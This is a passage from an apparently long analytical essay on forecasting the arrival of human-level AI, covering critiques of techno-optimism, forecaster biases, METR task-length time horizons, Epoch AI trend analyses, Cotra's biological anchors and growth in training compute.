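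Obstacles may also multiply. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, in which innovations appear faster than new bottlenecks, at about the same rate, or more slowly. Steady or rising effort would give very different results in each. Bloom and colleagues found that each advance now takes more research than it used to, which counts against assuming the first world.

Techno-optimists can reply that people often get around an obstacle without removing it. The economist Julian Simon argued that when a resource runs short, new ideas let an economy use less of it or switch to another. Danaher cites the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. AI has arguably followed the same pattern, since training on text avoided the need for the detailed brain scans that Kurzweil had counted on. This is a good reason not to treat any one obstacle as final,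 but it doesn't help predict how long getting around one will take.

### Why possibility gives no date

The claims about minds and physical possibility would be just as true if human-level AI were five years away or five thousand. A simple model makes this clear. Suppose a milestone needs a total amount of research D, and researchers do an amount E each year. If E stays constant, the time to the milestone is:

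T = D ÷ E

If machines can do the work, D is finite, and if development never stops, E stays above zero. Together, these assumptions make T finite but put no upper limit on it. With E at 10 units a year, the milestone arrives in ten years if D is 100 units and in ten thousand years if D is 100,000. Confidence that obstacles will be overcome suggests that D isn't enormous, but it doesn't give a figure.

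Bostrom makes this point about molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building objects atom by atom with tiny machines. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in a 1986 book, and Bostrom wrote in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. Bostrom added that even if Drexler was right about the physics, it was very hard to know in advance how difficult the work would be or how long it would take. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

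The claim that AI will arrive within decades therefore needs its own evidence, and people have often made confident predictions with little. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared a technological singularity inevitable, but held that the technical route to it was unpredictable and unimportant. In 1993, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. AI has since outdone human experts in parts of mathematics, so Vinge may have been wrong by only a few years, but his 1983 argument could not have shown this.

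Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys reflect the same assumptions, because many of the experts may have taken their expectations from Kurzweil and Vinge. The response rate was 31%, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. The complaint is reasonable for those surveys, but it applies much less to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which drew on thousands of people who had published at the field's leading venues.

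The better reply today is that forecasters can estimate D and E, or something close to them, from measured trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. These estimates may still be badly wrong, but people can check them without an opinion about human destiny.

### The charge of wishful thinking

Danaher considers the charge of irrationality the most serious criticism of techno-optimism. In one version, Michael Keary argues that climate policy models often assume technology will improve smoothly, although past progress came in bursts and depended partly on luck. In a harsher version, the philosopher Alexander Wilson argues that optimists have no reliable probabilities for the future and so behave as if their faith could be rewarded backward in time. Danaher replies that pessimists have no reliable probabilities either, but he concedes that predictions about technology more than a few years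 ahead are dubious.

Wishful thinking should leave a pattern in predictions. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly proposed one, the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed it. It holds that people predict that a technology which could save them from death will arrive shortly before they would otherwise expect to die. A 30-year-old would therefore predict it in about fifty years and a 60-year-old in about twenty. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and hopes to live indefinitely, predicts the singularity for 2045, when he would be 97.

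Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy. If the law held, many of the dates should have fallen close to the predictor's expected death, but they found no such cluster.

They found instead that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. A forecast that is always twenty years away contains almost no information. Twenty years is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember the prediction if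 it fails.

Forecasters writing in 2026 would be predicting the mid-2040s if they were still giving the customary answer of about twenty years, but Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. The survey median for machines that can do all tasks moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. These dates could be wrong, but habit doesn't explain them. The wish to be saved in time doesn't explain them well either, because a healthy 35-year-old would benefit almost as much if AI arrived in 2050.

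In *How to Think about Progress* (2024), Agar, Stuart Whatley and Dan Weijers describe a subtler error they call horizon bias, the tendency to assume that if a technology is possible, it is also close. People can make this mistake even if they aren't hoping for the technology. The remaining work looks like mere engineering to someone who has read a detailed description of a molecular assembler or an uploaded mind, because the description leaves out the problems that nobody has discovered yet. In terms of the simple model, this is the mistake of inferring that D is small because it is finite.

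Horizon bias is a good objection to any forecast based on a description of the finished technology, but a weaker one to a forecast based on how existing systems have improved, because that evidence includes the problems researchers met and how long they took to solve them. The bias can still affect the last step of such a forecast. A forecaster who sees AI doing a month-long software project may picture it running a company and underestimate how much has to be solved in between.

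Optimistic forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Danaher cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, partly because they looked after themselves. He thinks a society's belief in its own abilities could work in the same way, provided that people act on it. For AI, this effect could be large. Fisher and Severini argue that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Investors who expect AI to arrive soon fund more data centres, which may bring it sooner. A forecaster should account for this effect by counting the money spent, without adding a further adjustment for enthusiasm.

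### Whose interests the forecasts serve

Some critics say the forecasts serve an ideology. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism with several related movements, including effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. As Fisher and Severini summarise it, Gebru and Torres charge that techno-optimism and its brand of transhumanism rest less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a new form of eugenics.

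Grba adds a commercial motive. He says the AI industry habitually overstates what its products can do, and argues that even warnings about dangerous AI can help the companies that issue them. If AI is as dangerous as the leading companies say, governments might license only those companies to build it.

These criticisms may correctly explain why some people hold these beliefs, but the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy.

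A forecaster's motives affect how much anyone should trust a bare assertion. Suppose the head of an AI company announces that human-level AI is five years away. If there is a 90% chance that this person would say so when it was true, and an 80% chance when it was false, the announcement is very weak evidence. Someone who started at 50% should move to about 53%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) is roughly 0.53. But motives have no bearing on a published count of chips or a proof that anyone can check, so the right response to a self-interested forecaster is to ignore the confident tone and examine the data.

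Grba also makes two arguments that don't depend on motives. The first is that intelligence has no precise definition, so nobody can measure how close AI is to the human level. Forecasters can largely avoid this problem by choosing milestones defined by tasks. The second is that human-level AI would be a unique event, so forecasters have no precedents for calibrating their predictions. This argument is stronger, but it supports a wide range of dates rather than specifically a late one.

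Doubters have motives too. Fisher and Severini blame universities for decades of dismissing long-run questions about technology, and Danaher notes that intellectuals have tended to find pessimism more respectable than optimism. A professor who predicts a transformation that never comes looks more foolish than one who misses a transformation that many others also missed. Doubters can also be attached to a particular kind of curve. In 2005 Modis, a physicist who fits S-curves to history, projected that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population, but the US figure was about 92% by the time Fisher and Severini were writing.

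The charge of wishful thinking is weakest against people who expect AI soon and dread it. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that warned of a risk of human extinction. One was Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible and who left Google the same month. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Fear can also distort a forecast, and More warns that dwelling on catastrophes can make them seem inevitable. But hope and fear are opposite biases, so when hopeful and fearful people arrive at similar dates, the reason may be something else they have in common, which is often that they have seen the same data.

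### A compute-based forecast without transhumanism

One way to test how far a forecast depends on transhumanism is to remove every transhumanist premise and see what is left. A simple forecast based on compute uses two quantities. Let R be the number of times more effective compute the milestone needs than today's best systems use, and G the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Then:

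years to the milestone = log R ÷ log G

As a hypothetical example, if effective compute grows eightfold a year, a milestone that needs a thousand times more compute is about 3.3 years away, and one that needs a million times more is only twice as far away.

The calculation doesn't depend on the belief that people should become posthuman, the hope of uploading, the completion conjecture or the law of accelerating returns. It doesn't require progress to be good, or technology in general to be speeding up. Someone who finds transhumanism repellent but uses the same R and G would have to accept the same date.

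Two remaining assumptions resemble transhumanist ones. The first is that R is finite, meaning that enough effective compute would produce a system able to do the work. This is the weak version of the claim about minds and machines, and a forecaster can treat it as uncertain. For example, they might give a 20% chance that no amount of compute would be enough with anything like present methods. Their curve for the milestone would then level off at 80% unless they expected a different method to succeed. Their median would also move to the later year when the original curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5.

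The other assumption is that G stays high for long enough. A techno-optimist might trust chip makers, power companies and investors to overcome any obstacle. A forecaster who doesn't share that trust needs evidence about each of them. If effective compute grew eightfold a year for two years and then only doubled each year, the thousandfold increase would take six years instead of 3.3.

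## When a past trend in AI can be projected forward

Forecasts based on compute or benchmark scores assume that the recent growth rate will continue. Researchers have tested this assumption on dozens of other technologies by projecting earlier data forward and comparing the projections with later data. The projections were useful for a few years and became steadily less reliable after that. AI is harder to forecast than most technologies because its record is short and people disagree about how to measure its progress.

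### How well trends predicted other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for predicting how costs fall, using data on 62 technologies from transistors to beer. For each year in the record, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and used it to forecast later costs. Two of the formulas matter most here. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

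Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well. They performed similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling equals a fall of about 7% a year. The two laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its usual rate. If growth slowed, costs would keep falling at the same yearly rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues had data on few technologies whose production had dropped much, so they couldn't test this case well.

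AI's record has the same gap. The trends in AI all come from years in which companies spent more and more on it, so they can't show what would happen if spending levelled off. Checking one law's forecast against the other's doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

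Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

In this model a technology never makes up for a bad year. The next year's progress starts from wherever the last year ended, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster also has to estimate the average yearly change from past data, and will get it slightly wrong. If the forecaster uses m past yearly changes to predict τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to:

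τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate. A mistake of one percentage point a year becomes roughly ten points after ten years, so the squared error grows with τ². More data makes this mistake smaller. With five years of data, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 30 for ten. These are squared errors, so the typical error after ten years is five times as large as after one.

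The two terms are equal when τ equals m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from misjudging the rate. For an AI trend that began in 2024, that point is about three years ahead.

These errors are in logarithms, so they multiply or divide the projected value by some factor. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, a factor of four. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, a factor of about 27.

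AI forecasts may well have larger errors than these. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Yearly shocks to the cost of transistors were about twelve times as large as those to the cost of US milk. They had also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known to exclude nuclear power, so the results for the other 53 somewhat overstate how accurate forecasts would have been at the time.

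Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgement and statistical models for six energy technologies. Both tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Cost per unit is a poor measure of AI progress, because AI systems keep gaining abilities that earlier ones lacked at any price. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a different measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. The AI itself is usually several times faster.

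METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, relating the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

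Here a is higher for more capable systems, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power of a/b. If b is 1 and a is 6, the horizon is 64 minutes. Increasing a to 7 doubles the horizon to 128 minutes.

The success rate at the horizon is an average over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

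METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Later models improved faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year.

The formula does not assume exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses release dates only to plot the results, so the steady doubling is an empirical finding about these tasks. Errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans don't seem to explain it either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed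 by less than 10% in every version.

### Whether AI progress has accelerated

A faster trend on one set of tasks might be a quirk of those tasks. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI therefore looked for acceleration in four measures. These were METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one number per model; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

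Epoch AI tried eight types of curve on each measure, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Like Nagy and colleagues, it fitted each curve to the early data and checked the predictions against later data, mainly up to six months ahead. This helps avoid choosing a curve that matches the past closely but predicts badly.

Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. The best predictions for those three came from drawing two lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so the data could not determine the exact growth rate. The choice of curve makes little difference six months ahead, but a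 hyperbola and a straight line give very different forecasts for 2030.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. The benchmark gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and AI companies had not focused on this kind of problem. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a change in the trend.

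The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train models on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards each correct answer. The three measures are therefore better evidence of acceleration in work that a computer can check than in work generally.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, so the best score rose by 24 points in fifteen months, or about 19 points a year. In September, Epoch AI had put the trend since late 2024 at about 14 points a year. Two models are too few to establish another acceleration, but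 there is no sign of a return to the slower trend.

### From a doubling time to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

months to the target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. This starting point is rough, because 16 hours was the upper limit of what METR could measure reliably that spring. A working year is about 2,000 hours and a working month about 167.

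| Target | Doublings needed | At one per 7 months | At one per 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months (March 2028) | 14 months (May 2027) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months (April 2030) | 28 months (July 2028) |

The projected dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could change the measured horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, so it would shift every date by about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. Choosing the slower pace over the faster one delays the date for a work-year horizon by 21 months.

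METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update, in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the news site The Information reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, a work-month is 2.1 doublings away and a work-year 5.6. If that pace continued from November 2026, the horizon would reach a work-month around the middle of 2027 and a work-year around the summer of 2028, almost the same dates as in the table's faster column.

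### What the units mean

These dates depend on each doubling being about as hard as the last. It may not be, because the time a task takes a person is only a stand-in for how difficult the task is for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian tested how closely the time a task takes humans matches its difficulty for AI. They used METR's data to estimate the difficulty of each of 228 tasks based on which AIs solved it, then compared these estimates with the human times. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length and difficulty were almost unrelated. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another easy stretch, or an unusually hard one, between a week and a year.

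Some people expect AI to move easily from tasks of several weeks to tasks of several months, which would make its time horizon (the length of task it can complete) grow faster than exponentially. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, describes the argument that the planning and error-correction needed for the shorter tasks should also be enough for the longer ones. A reader replied that handling multi-week tasks well doesn't make junior programmers ready to lead a project lasting years. This objection seems fair, since longer projects also demand different skills, such as deciding what to build.

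The definition of success also affects the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post, replaces METR's fixed 50% success rate with that of the people METR hired, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The horizon is then the longest task on which the AI is more reliable than they are. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's definition over the same period.

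The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use the time tasks take humans, but its units come from a statistical model. Models of this type assume that a system's score follows an S-shaped curve as the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty changes. On the standard curve, a system level with a benchmark scores 50%, a system one unit above it scores 73%, and a system two units above it scores 88%. The statistician's choice of curve therefore makes a rise from 50% to 73% count as the same amount of progress as a rise from 73% to 88%. A straight line on the index doesn't show that AI is becoming more useful at a constant rate.

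Tests also become less precise as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than separate 16 hours from a work-month in the table. METR had already enlarged its set of tasks in January, more than doubling the number lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). But long tasks are expensive to test on people. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and had to use an expert's estimate instead, which Cotra says was more common for the long ones.

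### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, can be scored by a program, and need no knowledge of a particular company or earlier conversations. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

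*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the task length estimated from METR's trend was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR horizons of the newest models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a 33-fold gap is too large for measurement error alone to explain.

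The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by some 20 months at the faster pace. Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Farmer and Lafond's formula shows that four months of data is very little for estimating a growth rate, but companies could settle whether the gap is widening fairly soon by publishing more data.

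Other evidence suggests that AI is less useful than its scores imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index. METR's November update, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

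Even a perfect measure would not give a date for a superhuman AI researcher, because nobody knows what score such a system would have. A one-month horizon might be enough if researchers' work divides neatly into month-long pieces, but otherwise even a one-year horizon might not be. In the table, choosing a year instead of a month adds 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one. Uncertainty about the target and the pace is enough to spread the date from May 2027 to April 2030.

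### How recent forecasters did

Despite these objections to extending AI trends, most recent forecasting errors were underestimates of progress. In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

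| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
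| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

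Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Farmer and Lafond's formula would predict this pattern of small errors over one year and large ones over several, although random errors should have fallen both above and below the actual results.

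Todd attributes many of his errors to his decision to forecast between two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or return to its old rate, and his forecasts were often about halfway between the two. Over two years, the time horizon grows by a factor of 11 at the old rate, doubling every seven months, and by a factor of 64 at the faster rate, doubling every four months. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 26, which is about 2.4 times too low if the fast trend continues and 2.4 times too high if the old rate returns.

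A compromise like this was reasonable when the fast trend was based on a few models. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the gains from a lucky burst of progress remain, but growth returns to its average rate. If the burst comes from a new method that keeps working, there is no reason to expect the old rate to return until the method stops producing gains. By April 2026, Epoch AI's test supported the new-method explanation, since a separate trend for reasoning models predicted later results better than a single line through all the data. Todd had moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

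Still, these forecasters were all wrong about the same 18 months, so their errors are closer to one surprise than to dozens. The surprises were mostly in benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. The forecasters' errors are therefore not a reason to move every AI forecast earlier. But a forecaster who expects the fast trend to end should have a specific cause in mind, such as a shortage of chips or of money to buy them, and a rough date for when it will take effect.

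## Computing power: growth, limits and how much is needed

Shortages of chips, electricity or money would end the fast trend by slowing the growth of compute. To use compute to predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster needs to know how much compute the milestone requires and how fast the supply is growing. Forecasters have estimated the requirement since the 1980s, mostly by comparing computers with the human brain, and their estimates differ by factors of thousands or more. Supply is easier to measure. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and several forecasters expect this growth to slow after about 2028.

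### Why forecasters count compute

Epoch AI's 2023 *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* sets out the usual case for focusing on compute. Almost all the most impressive AI systems of the previous decade used more compute than anyone could have afforded in 1980. Many researchers had expected to need the right theory of intelligence first, but simple methods repeatedly worked once computing became cheap enough.

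Compute also seemed likely to run short before data did. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) multiplied by the amount of training text. Increasing both at the same rate is most efficient, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text.

Each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain on many benchmarks, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. This lets forecasters project performance from compute, but it also means steady progress requires exponential growth in compute.

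### Estimates from the brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Moravec had already changed his date to 2040 by then.

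Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith put the figure at about 10¹⁵, which is 20 times lower. If compute doubles every year, even a 2,000-fold error in the estimate would shift the date when computers match the brain by only eleven years.

A more serious problem is that Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the compute needed to *run* a brain, while most of the difficulty in AI is in training. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the compute needed to *train* transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's 2026 review of the forecast, explains the method. Cotra made four estimates:

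1. the compute needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020;
2. how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement;
3. how fast computing would get cheaper;
4. how much companies would be willing to spend.

The forecast date is when a company can afford the compute that training requires.

Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which Epoch AI has summarised, to estimate how much computing power is needed. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three more anchors start from the brain's processing power and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training a comparable network would need. These three differ in how long the AI must work on a task before anyone can tell whether a change has improved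 its performance. The last anchor uses the size of the human genome.

The lifetime anchor comes to about 10²⁴ operations, based on Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain and a span of 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Astral Codex Ten gives roughly the same figure for the training of GPT-4, which could not do most jobs. A lifetime's worth of compute was therefore not enough to train an AI that could, at least with the methods of 2023. Cotra's median across all the anchors was far higher, at 10³⁵ operations.

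Cotra (2022) later summarised the result as a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about AI, argues that all such estimates compare the wrong things. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

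A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip performs billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast chip can do parallel work one step at a time, but some sequential work can't be done in parallel. Yudkowsky concludes that a well-designed machine could match a brain with fewer operations.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. Cotra did include a rate of algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubts that one steady rate can represent the invention of new methods. On his reading, her rate implied that researchers using 2006 methods could have matched any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the compute, which he finds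 absurd. He also notes that her median estimate of 2050, published in 2020, fits an old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away.

This objection is strong against using a biological anchor to estimate the computing power AI will probably need, but weaker against using it as an upper limit. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, a better method could only make AI arrive sooner.

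Epoch AI's 2023 framework estimates an upper limit on the training compute needed for human-level AI without relying on comparisons with the brain. It makes the questionable assumption that if nobody can tell an AI's scientific papers from those written by humans, the AI is as competent as the human writers. As training compute grows, a judge needs a longer sample to distinguish the AI's text from human text, and scaling laws predict how much longer. With 2022 algorithms, the framework estimates that passing for human over the length of a typical scientific paper would take less than about 10³⁵ operations. This limit is close to Cotra's median estimate.

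### What became of the 2050 forecast

Most people who follow AI closely now expect human-level AI well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the rate since then has been closer to 200%, or threefold. Smaller errors went in the same direction. According to a comparison by John Crox, Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

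Cotra said she had researched this part of the model least. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an image classifier from 2012 had become an easy task.

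The effect on the date is large. OpenAI used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so Cotra's median requirement was a trillion times more. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that gap takes about 22 years to close, and at 10.7-fold it takes fewer than twelve, which gives a date of about 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than the 2042 that constant 3.6-fold growth would give.)

Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the anchors were about right and only the growth rate was wrong, but it is too early to say. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, for example, effective compute would have grown by a factor of ten million to a few hundred million since GPT-3. Cotra's median would then have been too high by a factor of several thousand or more, unless transformative AI needs far more compute than a superhuman AI researcher does.

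The AI Futures Project no longer bases its estimates on the brain. It chooses the time horizon it thinks full automation of coding would need, then projects METR's trend to estimate the effective compute required. The right time horizon is still a guess, as the biological estimates were, but new AI systems provide evidence about the trend every few months. The group still thinks the older forecasters did surprisingly well for their time. One of them, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has since 2001 put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

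### How fast compute is growing

The compute used in a training run depends on how much a company spends on chips, how much computation each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that over the past decade spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year and computation per dollar about 1.5-fold. Together these give 3.75-fold annual growth, close to the fourfold annual growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Including algorithmic progress of threefold a year, effective compute has grown about elevenfold a year.

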